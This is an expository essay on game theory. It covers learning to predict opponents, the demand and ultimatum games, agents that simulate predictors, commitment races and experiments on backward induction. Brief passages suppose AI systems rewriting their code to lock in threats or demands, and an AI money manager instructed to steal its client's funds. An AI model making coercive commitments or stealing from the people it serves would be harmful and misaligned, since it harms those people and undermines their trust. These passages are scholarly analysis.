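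Nachbar (1996) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this problem is very general. The theorem concerns sets of strategies that the players regard as normal, such as all the strategies a computer program of limited length could carry out. These sets must be *neutral*, which means, among other things, that they don't depend on the payoffs, that they treat the players alike, and that if they contain a strategy, they also contain trivial variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

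In matching pennies, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose Ann's best response to her beliefs is a deterministic strategy, and that it is in the set Bob considers.
2. Bob could copy this strategy and swap heads and tails wherever necessary so that he wins every round. Since this is a trivial variation, it is in the set Ann considers.
3. If Bob used the copy, Ann would learn to predict it. She would then see that her own strategy loses every round and that switching would pay.
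4. Her strategy therefore wasn't a best response to her beliefs, which contradicts the first step.

So if Ann can learn to predict every strategy in her set, her best response must lie outside Bob's set. The same argument applies to Bob. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) wrote that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

Randomizing doesn't avoid this. If a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that it could turn into. Nachbar assumes that at least one of these is in the set, because it is simpler than the randomizing one. By the argument above, that deterministic strategy isn't a best response, so the randomizing strategy can't be one either.

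The theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has a weakly dominant option, as long as the players are impatient enough. In matching pennies, and in the game where Ann and Bob want to meet but prefer different places, the theorem holds however patient they are. Nachbar later extended it to players who randomize and only approximately maximize their payoffs. The proof relies on each strategy having an "evil twin". If the opponent used the twin, a player who learned to predict it would discover that her own strategy was a mistake.

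Suppose Ann and Bob each consider every strategy that looks back no more than three rounds. Each needs the whole history to work out which of these strategies the other is using, so each one's best response looks back further than three rounds. Similarly, if the limit were a hundred rounds, each one's best response would look back further than a hundred.

Ann and Bob could start with beliefs that happen to include each other's strategies, but Nachbar argues that caution alone doesn't give them such beliefs. For both to optimize and predict well, their expectations must already largely fit together before the first round. Nachbar doesn't claim that learning must fail, or even that it probably will.

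### Foster and Young's impossibility result

Nachbar's theorem leaves open whether players could do better with less cautious beliefs or another way of learning. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), describe games in which no beliefs or learning rule would help.

Their main example is a version of matching pennies in which the loser buys the winner a treat. The treat depends on which sides the coins show. If both show heads, for instance, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. Each player knows how much they value each treat and how much they mind paying for it, but not the other's values. These values never change.

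Suppose Bob has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, and tails is next in the pattern. Ann predicts tails, so she shows tails. But if Bob is good at predicting Ann, he foresees this and shows heads, and her prediction is wrong. The same happens with any prediction that makes a player sure which side to show. For both to predict well, at least one of them must randomize, and the other must know roughly with what probabilities.

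A player who maximizes expected utility randomizes only if both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose Bob gets 1.03 if he wins with tails, 1 if he wins with heads, and −1 if he loses. If he thinks Ann will show heads with probability *h*, heads is worth 1 − 2*h* to him and tails is worth 2.03*h* − 1. The two are equal only if *h* is 200/403, or about 49.6%. If he thinks the probability is 50%, he shows tails for certain. Ann would then show tails too if she could predict him, and his estimate of 50% would be wrong.

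Bob's forecast would be exactly 200/403 only by an extraordinary coincidence. Ann doesn't know his payoffs, so her behaviour can't depend on them, and neither can his forecast of it. The forecast depends only on his initial beliefs, his way of learning and the moves so far. Ten rounds of matching pennies can go in 4^10 ways, so he has at most about a million possible forecasts for round 11. If his payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that any of these forecasts makes him exactly indifferent is zero. This is true for every round, so with probability one he never randomizes.

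James Jordan had already used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who also care about later rounds. The argument is harder to make for these players because they might fall into predictable patterns of reward and punishment without randomizing.

Foster and Young suppose that both players learn to predict well, and look at a long stretch of rounds in which the players' forecasts are nearly right. Each player can get an average of about 0 by tossing a coin. The game is almost zero-sum, so neither player can expect much more than 0 if both forecasts are accurate. If Ann were almost certain to show heads in the next round, Bob would foresee this, show tails and win about 1, then toss a coin in every later round. This would give him more than he can expect, which is a contradiction. So both players must randomize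 in every round of the stretch, which requires both to be exactly indifferent. Foster and Young show that this indifference again has probability zero.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. If small random errors are added to the payoffs, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. The standard for learning is fairly lenient, because it allows badly mistaken predictions as long as they become rare enough for the average squared error to go to zero.

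An outside observer can find regularities more easily than the players can. In matching pennies, if each player assumes that the opponent will show heads as often as in the past and chooses a best response, the frequencies of heads and tails approach equilibrium. Someone watching could correctly say that Bob shows heads about half the time. But Ann needs to know what he intends to do next, and on any given round he has a definite intention.

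### Which assumptions the result needs

Foster and Young place no restrictions on the players' beliefs, learning rules or patience, so the result depends on the other assumptions.

The main theorem requires conflict between the players. In a coordination game, if Ann's prediction about Bob makes her sure to choose A, that prediction can still be right after Bob predicts her choice, because he then chooses A too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares only about the current round defects whatever she predicts. Foster and Young extend part of the result to all finite games by assuming that payoffs vary according to a normal distribution. This works because the variations can be large enough to make any game resemble matching pennies, and the extension shows only that learning may fail.

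The players also have to be uncertain about each other's payoffs. If both know that every win is worth exactly 1 and every loss exactly −1, each can toss a fair coin and expect the other to do the same.

The assumption of perfect rationality is just as important. Suppose Ann and Bob toss fair coins in the version where Bob gets 1.03 for winning with tails, and each expects the other to do so. Their forecasts are then exactly right. Bob could do better by always showing tails, but he would gain only 0.0075 a round on average. If he ignored gains that small, Ann could go on predicting his probabilities perfectly. She can't because he takes every advantage he sees, however small. So learning that he is perfectly rational gives her a reason to doubt that she will ever be able to predict him.

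### Classes that contain their own best responses

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem for the class of all strategies that programs can carry out if they share a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use it. This class includes every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out. Its members can be put in a numbered list, so a prior can give each a positive probability. A program with access to the oracle can calculate a best response to such a prior, so that best response is also in the class.

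In 2016, Leike and colleagues thought Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, concluded that that paper hadn't fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and supplied a proof. They also corrected the claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian. In repeated matching pennies with known payoffs, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

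This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem because the class violates one of its assumptions. The theorem assumes that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that could result from its random choices. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy for which this fails. In round n, it uses the oracle to find what the nth program on the numbered list of programs would do, and does the opposite. Each deterministic program on the list therefore eventually makes a move that this strategy would never make, so none of them could result from its random choices.

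Foster and Young's argument also fails here. It requires payoffs that could be any real number in some range, but Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a computer can calculate. The players' beliefs also depend on how the oracle treats programs that never produce a move, which can shift their forecasts enough to make heads and tails worth exactly the same.

The solution doesn't realistically explain how players come to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture. A program can approximate some reflective oracles, giving answers that eventually settle near the right ones, but nobody can tell in general how long this takes. If Ann and Bob had different oracles, the proof would not ensure that her prior included his strategy.

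### Players who don't know the game

Even a grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn the rules and payoffs. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeatedly play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that they have an opponent. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could win more often by showing tails when she shows heads.

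Neither player tries anything else, because each believes that any departure from the usual pattern will very probably bring a payoff of zero forever. Their current payoffs are good enough that the risk doesn't seem worthwhile. Both are rational given these beliefs, and they never correct the beliefs because they never test them.

Leike and colleagues show that a method called *Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the player explore, and if all the players do it, the probability that each plays close to a best response approaches 100%. But a player who explores this way doesn't always maximize expected utility given its beliefs, so it isn't rational in the ordinary sense.

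### Learning only what matters

Another response, from Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), is that players only need to be able to learn the play that results when both optimize, rather than every strategy in a set. Norman finds that this is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

Norman still has to exclude some games, using a test that Kang (2026) describes in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Suppose a player commits to a single move, and the opponent sees it and chooses a best response. A game fails the test if committing in this way would leave every player with less than the lowest payoff that the others could hold them to. In matching pennies, a player whose move the opponent foresees gets −1, although she could average 0 by tossing a coin. In the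 coordination game that pays 2 or 1, a player gets 2 if the opponent foresees that she will choose A. The players can learn to predict each other in the coordination game partly because neither loses by being predictable.

Kang applies this approach to agents based on large language models. These agents don't reliably maximize expected utility, so Kang has each one pick a single hypothesis about the opponent's strategy at random, according to the agent's current probabilities, and choose a best response to it. The expected loss from relying on one hypothesis shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two such picks would differ. When the agent gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10%, this bound is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02.

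Kang proves that play between such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, given three assumptions. The game must pass Norman's test. Each agent must choose its hypotheses from a finite set that includes the opponent's actual strategy. And the evidence must eventually narrow that set to the actual strategy, or to others that would lead the agent to make the same choice.

Kang also tested the method by having Qwen 3.5-27B, an open language model, play against itself in five repeated games, and reports that the results fit the theory. But Kang chose short menus of deterministic strategies known to meet the theorem's assumptions. The experiment therefore tests how well the model uses a suitable menu, not whether an agent would have one when it meets a stranger.

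### Learning in the ultimatum game

In a repeated ultimatum game, a proposer that offers $5 every time to a responder that always accepts can become certain that the responder will accept the next $5, without learning whether it would accept $1. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem guarantees accurate predictions only about what will actually happen, so this proposer would count as having learned successfully.

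Trying lower offers may not settle the matter, because repeating the game changes what it is rational for the responder to do. A responder that would accept $1 in a single game may refuse it now so that the proposer will offer $5 next time. It gives up $1 now to gain $4 in the next round, which is worthwhile if it values money in the next round more than a quarter as much as money now. Its refusal therefore doesn't show what it would do in the final round.

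How much the proposer can learn depends on what it already knows about how the responder decides. If it knows that the responder accepts every offer at or above some fixed minimum, four well-chosen offers are enough to find which of the eleven possible minimums the responder uses. If the responder might have any fixed answer to each offer, the proposer has to try all eleven offers. If the answers can depend on the history in any way, no number of offers is enough to determine the next answer. The proposer can't work out which of these situations it is in just from knowing that the responder is rational. It can rely on observation instead only if it has some other reason to expect a limited range of procedures.

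## Whether knowing more about an opponent always helps

Free information never lowers the expected payoff of somebody deciding alone, because she can always ignore it. This argument may not hold in a game, because the opponent can respond to what a player knows. If he knows that she has information about him, such as his whole program, he may expect her to use it and choose a different move.

### A demand game with one predictor

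Vladimir Slepnev used the demand game in 2011 to show how this can happen. Soares and Fallenstein retell his example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). Both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10. One player is a human, and the other is a program that follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the human completely.

The human doesn't know exactly how the program works, but she has heard that it predicts very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the program will predict this and write 1, because any other number would earn it nothing. So she writes 9. The program simulates her, finds that she writes 9, and writes 1.

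The program had a complete description of the human and earned $1. The human needed to know only that the program wants money, will know her number, and will treat that number as settled when it chooses its own. Knowing just that it was rational would not have been enough, since every number from 0 to 10 is a best response to some belief, but she did not need its code.

The program's ability to predict in effect turns the demand game into an ultimatum game, with the human as the proposer. One reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post about Slepnev's example, notes that the same thing would happen if the human showed her number and left the room before the other player wrote anything. Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

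The opponent's prediction doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller game from the LessWrong post, two players divide $3 and each writes 1 or 2. Writing 1 always earns $1. Writing 2 earns $2 if the opponent foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the opponent also writes 2. So writing 2 is better on average if the opponent predicts correctly more than half the time.

One commenter objected that the human is a perfect predictor too, because she correctly foresees that the program will write 1. That is true, but she foresees it by general reasoning about what a good predictor would do. She fixes her number without waiting to learn the program's, whereas the program's number depends on hers.

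The program's knowledge hurts it only because the human knows about it. If she thought the program was an ordinary player and wrote 5, it could also write 5. If she cautiously wrote 4, it could take 6. A player who secretly simulates an opponent can only gain from it.

### A program that always demands 9

We can replace the human with something simpler, such as a program that always outputs 9 or a rock with "9" painted on it. A player who knows this and wants money will still write 1. Some readers of the LessWrong post compared this to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Any driver who wants to live will swerve to avoid a car with a rock on the accelerator, so the car wins. Another reader replied that a rock can't win anything because it has no preferences. But somebody who has preferences can use the rock to play on her behalf.

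This table shows how many dollars the player on the left gets in the demand game against the player at the top. The best responder knows what a fixed program will do and writes whatever earns the most against it.

| | Always 9 | Always 5 | Best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 9** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Always 5** | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Best responder** | 1 | 5 | At most 5 on average |

The last entry follows from symmetry, because two copies of the same procedure in the same position have equal expected payoffs and only $10 to share. The best responder does as well as possible against both fixed programs, but "always 9" earns more against a best responder than another best responder does.

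The same reasoning shows that no decision procedure does best against every opponent. Take any procedure X:

- If X always writes 1 against the fixed demand of 9, then "always 9" earns $9 against X. X earns at most $5 on average against itself, so it isn't the best procedure to use against X.
- If X ever writes something else against the fixed demand, it averages less than $1 there. "Always 1" would do better.

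Barasz and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the Prisoner's Dilemma in a different way. In the demand game, the procedure can't escape even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of its opponent.

### Whether the test is fair

Defenders of logical decision theory can reply that they claim it does best only on fair problems, which reward a player for what it chooses, or would choose in other circumstances, and not for how it reaches its choices. Suppose X gives in to a natural rock but resists a program that somebody wrote to exploit X. The rock and the program both demand 9, but only the rock gets it. On this reply, a game against X is unfair, so doing worse than a rock in it doesn't count against a decision theory.

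This reply excludes too many games. X may itself be following the theory being defended. If a game against X is unfair, the claim that the theory does best no longer covers games between two of its own followers, which are among the games it was supposed to handle well.

The defenders have a better point, which is that a designer can't choose to have a rock that nobody chose. If she notices that rocks do well against X and therefore builds a program that always demands 9, X will resist that program. The theory might still be the best thing for her to build, even though a natural rock would earn more.

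This dispute also shows that an opponent's program can be an incomplete description of the opponent. Suppose Ann has read the one-line program "output 9", so she knows what it will do. If the program came about by accident, writing 1 gains her a dollar and has no further effect. If Bob submitted it because he expected her to give in, then she faces the demand only because her policy is to give in. She can't tell from the code which case she is in, so she would also have to know how Bob chose the program.

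### Agents that simulate their predictors

Slepnev's example is part of a discussion of *agent simulates predictor*, a variation on Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Logical decision theorists recommend taking only the closed box, because a good predictor will have foreseen that choice and filled the box.

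In the usual version, the predictor has more computing power than the agent. Suppose instead that the agent has more. The predictor searches proofs up to a certain length, and fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take that box alone. The agent can run this whole search itself before it chooses.

The agent might run the predictor's search for a proof that the agent will take only the closed box, then take whatever pays most given the result. If the search succeeded, the agent would know that the closed box was full and would take both boxes, so the predictor would have proved something false. The search therefore fails, the agent learns that the closed box is empty, and it takes both boxes for $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the search might reason that the predictor is reliable and take only the closed box. If this reasoning is short enough for the predictor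 to follow, the weaker agent gets $1,000,000.

One contributor to the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, an Alignment Forum post, partly defends taking both boxes because the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the predictor could find a "proof" that the agent takes one box whatever the agent does, and taking both would then pay more. The contributor still worries that the agent can prove that taking one box yields nothing but can't prove that it yields $1,000,000.

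### Commitment races

If learning about an opponent can make an agent worse off, the agent has a reason to commit first. When both sides see this, each may rush to commit before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this could happen to agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and threaten anyone who seems likely to give in.

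Kokotajlo calls an agent "first" if it commits before learning about the other agent's commitment, while the other learns about that commitment before choosing, regardless of clock time. An agent can also learn by thinking, for example by working out what another program will do, so it has to decide how long to think before it commits.

Suppose Ann and Bob can each commit to writing 9 in the demand game. A player who waits learns whether the other has committed, and writes 1 if so. If both wait, they both write 5. If Ann thinks Bob will commit with probability *x*, committing is worth 9(1 − *x*) to her and waiting is worth *x* + 5(1 − *x*), so she should commit if *x* is below 80%. In the only equilibrium where both players commit with the same probability, that probability is 80%. Both commit 64% of the time and get nothing. Each player averages $1.80, although they would get $5 each if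 both waited.

Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but calculate fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

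For example, suppose Ann and Bob divide $10, but the rules let Ann keep no more than $6. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $3.75 and Bob $6.25, so each gets 62.5% of the most they could have gained. If Ann commits to refusing less than $5 and Bob commits to refusing less than $6.25, their demands total $11.25 and they can't agree.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early also pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough to foresee it. As a group they would benefit from learning more first, but each one benefits from committing sooner. Another objection is that costly fights and surrender to threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system may be able to bind itself much more firmly than a person can, just by changing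 its code, and may be less restrained by concern for its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, another LessWrong post, lists it among several difficult issues that few people had previously considered.

The power to commit can help as well as harm. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that AI systems with this power could each promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise, as in a program equilibrium. But they could also use it to lock in incompatible demands.

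### Paying to simulate the opponent

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied when being able to predict an opponent helps. In their model, one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then chooses a best response. The other player doesn't find out whether this has happened.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system manage it. If she does and the company cooperates, they each gain $25,000. But the company may have instructed the system to steal the money, in which case Alice loses her $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If she can't check the system's instructions, the company steals with high probability in every equilibrium, so Alice keeps her money in the bank and nobody gains.

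Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system. The old equilibrium survives, but there is a new one in which the company plans to steal 7% of the time. Alice simulates the system with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6. These numbers make each player indifferent:

- If Alice simulates, she gains $25,000 with probability 0.93 and pays $7,000 for certain, so she expects to gain $16,250. If she trusts blindly, she expects 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, which is also $16,250.
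- If the company cooperates, it gains $25,000. If it plans to steal, it gains $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000.

Both players are better off than before. Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper. If it cost $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent between stealing and not stealing. The company would plan to steal only 1% of the time, and Alice's expected gain would rise to $23,750.

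Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to a move. Except in some games with ties, simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game, as long as simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount.

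In other games, simulation can help just one player or harm both. In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, it can help only the player who simulates. In the next example, Ann can simulate Bob, but this helps only Bob. Ann chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ann needs to know only that Bob is rational, and being able to find out more can halve her payoff. Left is better for Bob whatever Ann does, so if she knows only that he is rational, she expects Left, chooses Down and gets 2. But if Bob is sure that Ann will look at his move before choosing, he expects her to answer Left with Down, which gives him 1, and Right with Up, which gives him 2. He therefore chooses Right, and Ann gets 1. Letting Ann simulate Bob for free adds this equilibrium to the original one, and paying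 her to simulate him removes the original one.

Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which simulation harms both players. Bob can join Ann's business, which earns them 100 each, and he then protects his share with a four-letter password. Ann could try to guess it and steal his share, but there are 456,976 possibilities and she goes to jail if she is wrong, so she doesn't try. If she could cheaply simulate Bob choosing the password, she would steal the money. Bob foresees this and refuses to join, so neither of them earns the 100.

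In some games, simulation also benefits both players only if the player who simulates gives up some payoff to do so, but not too much. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. Deciding this is easy for typical games if the payoff given up is small enough.

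The model assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate and that only one player can do it. The simulated system also mustn't be able to tell a simulation from the real game, and its owner mustn't change the code after sharing it. If Alice doubted any of this, the simulation would be worth less to her.

### Resisting extreme demands

One proposed remedy is for an agent to choose a policy before it uses what it has learned. Soares and Fallenstein recommend this against blackmailers, who have no reason to threaten a system if they can predict that it will refuse to pay.

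Updateless decision theory already treats observations this way, but Slepnev's program writes 1 anyway. The program calculates the human's 9 rather than observing it, and then treats it as a fact that holds under every policy it considers. To avoid this, the program would have to choose its policy before simulating the human, when it doesn't know what she will write.

Suppose the program writes 5 whatever it finds. A human who knows this will also write 5, and the program gets $5 instead of $1. Against a rock with 9 written on it, the program gets nothing, and the number on the rock doesn't change. If a fraction *s* of opponents adapt to the program's policy and the rest always demand 9, insisting on 5 averages 5*s* dollars. Giving in earns $1 from every opponent, because those who adapt will also demand 9. Insisting is better if *s* is above 20%.

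A milder policy is to give in to a demand of 9 only 55% of the time and otherwise write 5, as Yudkowsky suggested for the ultimatum game. Opponents that adapt then do slightly better by writing 5, and the program still averages 55 cents against a rock. This policy does better than always giving in if just over 10% of opponents adapt.

The program could also try to give in only to opponents that can't adapt. That would save the dollar it loses by resisting a rock, but it would give other players a reason to submit programs that look like rocks. The program would then need to find out how its opponents came to make their demands.

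*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent should not simulate another until it has committed itself, so that the other can't influence its commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now suggests only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. An agent that commits before looking also can't adapt to its opponent. If it commits to 5 and meets a rock marked 3, it leaves $2 unclaimed, and if the rock is marked 6, it gets nothing when it could have had $4.

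## What happens when players are told the opponent is rational

So far, the players have drawn every conclusion they could compute from their information, but real players often don't. Suppose an experimenter tells Row that Column is rational, in the game where Column always gets more from Left and Row should play Up if she expects Left. Row might still play Down because she doubts the statement and thinks Column could well choose Right. Or she might believe it but not work out that a rational Column chooses Left, perhaps because she hasn't looked at Column's payoffs.

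Players may doubt that Column is rational, or they may struggle to infer what a rational Column would do. Better evidence about Column would remove the doubt, and a lesson in game theory would help with the inference, so experimenters can try to tell the two problems apart by giving players either the evidence or the lesson, but not both.

### Bargaining with a computer

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues did this in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), using a bargaining game of up to three rounds. The first player proposes how to divide some money. If the second player rejects the proposal, the amount shrinks and the second player makes one. If the first player rejects that, the amount shrinks again and the first player makes a last proposal.

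Suppose the amounts are $5, $2.50 and $1.25. The last round is an ultimatum game, so if both players want only money, the first player can keep nearly all of the $1.25. The second player therefore has to offer about $1.25 of the $2.50 in the second round, which leaves her $1.25. So the first player should offer about $1.25 in the first round and keep $3.75. In the experiments, backward induction also gave an offer of $1.25, while an equal split was $2.50.

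| Whom the players faced | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Other people | $2.11 |
| A computer known to follow the backward-induction strategy | $1.84 |
| The same kind of computer, after the players had learned backward induction | $1.22 |

Players facing a computer have no reason to be fair to it, and they don't have to worry that it will reject a low offer out of anger or confusion. Yet offers fell by only 27 cents, which left about two thirds of the gap between $2.11 and $1.25. The instruction then lowered offers by another 62 cents, although the players learned nothing new about the computer.

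This is good evidence that most of these players had trouble with the inference. If they had only doubted that the computer would play this way, a lesson in backward induction shouldn't have brought their offers almost exactly to the recommended amount. The lesson may have reduced some doubts too, because it is easier to believe that a computer follows a strategy once you understand it. Players may also have taken the lesson as a hint about what the experimenters wanted them to do.

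The experimenters also had more direct evidence of what the players were thinking about, because they recorded where the players looked. In *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory* (2001), Vincent Crawford explains that the computer screen hid the amounts for each round, and players could uncover them as often as they liked. Someone reasoning backwards should look at the last amount, then the second, then the first. Players who had learned backward induction tended to do this, and the others didn't. Untrained players whose searches came closer to this order also tended to make offers closer to $1.25.

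The players faced a different partner and different amounts each time, so they couldn't gradually learn how a particular opponent behaved. The games against humans and the games against computers had mostly different players. But the players who received the instruction had already faced the computer without it, so the fall from $1.84 to $1.22 is a change within the same group.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the departure from backward induction and fairness explains some of it. They also point out that fairness alone doesn't easily explain why players offered the computer $1.84. If the players could all reason backwards and only wanted to be fair to other people, they would have offered the computer $1.25 from the start.

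Johnson and colleagues then paired trained players with untrained ones, and offers averaged $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. A trained player can work out what a rational opponent would do but has good reason to doubt that an untrained opponent will do it. But the average doesn't prove that trained players adjusted their offers for this reason. It would be nearly the same if half the offers came from trained players who still offered $1.22 and half from untrained players who still offered $2.11.

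Crawford also describes experiments by Binmore and four colleagues, who had people play four bargaining games of one or two rounds, 20 times each. Proposers demanded less in the second round of a two-round game than in an equivalent one-round game. Backward induction assumes that the earlier round makes no difference, because the remaining choices and payoffs are the same.

Binmore and his colleagues also found that players paid less attention to changes in the expected payoff from continuing than to equal changes in payoffs that ended the game. For example, suppose Ann can take $3 now or continue to a bargaining round that would earn her $4 if both players were rational. Under backward induction, her decision stays the same if we replace that round with a payment of $4. But she may take the $3 when she has to work out the $4 herself, even if she would choose the $4 when it is written down.

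### Offers in the ultimatum game

Proposers in the ultimatum game face a much easier inference, but they still rarely offer what the classical theory recommends. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* cites Camerer's 2003 survey, in which typical offers are 40% to 50% of the money. With $10 to divide, that is $4 or $5, rather than the $1 the theory recommends.

A proposer who cares only about money may make these offers because she expects responders to refuse low ones, so the offers don't show that proposers are irrational, or even generous. If responders are certain to accept $5, offering $1 earns her more on average only if they accept it more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56%.

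Suppose responders accept $5 every time, $4 nine times in ten, $3 seven times in ten, $2 half the time and $1 three times in ten. The proposer would then average $5 by offering $5, $5.40 by offering $4, $4.90 by offering $3, $4 by offering $2 and $2.70 by offering $1. The best offer is $4, even though a rational responder who wanted only money would accept $1. A proposer who believed the classical prediction would offer $1 and earn half of what she could have.

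Telling this proposer that the responder is rational might not change her mind. She can believe that the responder maximizes expected utility and still doubt that its utility is the money it receives. To get the classical offer, the experimenter has to persuade her that the responder is rational, wants only money, and will still act this way when the offer comes.

The book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* lists the ultimatum game among three games in which the simple theory with selfish players fails in the laboratory. It counts this failure against subgame perfection but not against Nash equilibrium, which allows any offer. Subgame perfection excludes offers of $4 or $5 only if the theorist is right about the responder's payoffs.

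### Chess players in the centipede game

In the centipede game, the inference is longer, and a player may also doubt whether the opponent can make it. Two research teams tried to reduce both problems by recruiting chess players, who are practiced at thinking several moves ahead. Both teams used the same version of the game, in which the total money doubles with each move.

| Who stops | First player gets | Second player gets |
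|---|---|---|
| First player at move 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Second player at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
| First player at move 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Second player at move 4 | $8 | $32 |
| First player at move 5 | $64 | $16 |
| Second player at move 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody | $256 | $64 |

By backward induction, the first player should stop at once and take $4. Ordinary players rarely do. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) describes an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey in which only 37 of 662 games ended at the first move.

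In *Field centipedes* (2009), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had chess players play the centipede game, and 69% of those who moved first stopped immediately. The data cover 211 games, according to Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), an online tutorial that analyses them. All 26 Grandmasters who moved first stopped immediately, as did 22 of 29 International Masters and 11 of 15 Federation Masters. These are the three highest titles in chess, in descending order. Among a group of students, only 7.5% stopped at the first move.

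The researchers also had students and chess players play the game ten times in a laboratory. The abstract of an earlier version of *Field Centipedes* reports that pairs of chess players quickly reached the outcome that backward induction predicts, while pairs of students did not. This outcome was ten times as common when students played chess players as when students played each other.

If the students were the ones who stopped, knowing more about the opponent must have changed their behaviour, because they hadn't become better at backward induction. "The opponent is a chess player" would then have had roughly the effect that "the opponent is rational" is meant to have. This suggests that many students can make at least part of the inference but don't expect other students to make it. Palacios-Huerta and Volij accordingly emphasize a player's assessment of the opponent's rationality, which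 they think matters more here than altruism.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the experiment at two American chess tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Of the 103 pairs of players they recruited, 102 played the centipede game. Only 3.9% of the players who moved first stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. Nearly 45% of the games reached the fifth move.

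Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing other chess players, while Levitt and colleagues kept players in separate rooms and didn't tell them who their opponents were. But Levitt's players probably assumed that anyone taking part at a chess tournament was a chess player too. Levitt and colleagues also had each pair play two other games, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference in results. Among the pairs who played the centipede game first, even fewer first players stopped at once (1.9%).

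A selfish first player gets $4 if she stops immediately. If she continues and plans to stop at her next turn, she gets $2 if the second player stops and $16 otherwise. So she should stop immediately only if she is more than 6/7, or about 86%, sure that the second player will stop. The threshold is the same at every move up to the fifth, because the payoffs grow at a steady rate.

A first player who is 90% sure should therefore stop, while one who is 80% sure should continue, even though both might agree that chess players are generally rational. A fairly small difference in the players' confidence could have produced a large difference between the two experiments. This is only one possible explanation, because nobody measured the players' expectations.

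In Levitt and colleagues' experiment, players who doubted that their opponents would stop were right, since only about a tenth of the games ended at the second move. First players who continued at the start earned $44.85 on average. A first player who trusted the label "rational" and expected the second player to stop would have stopped immediately and earned $4.

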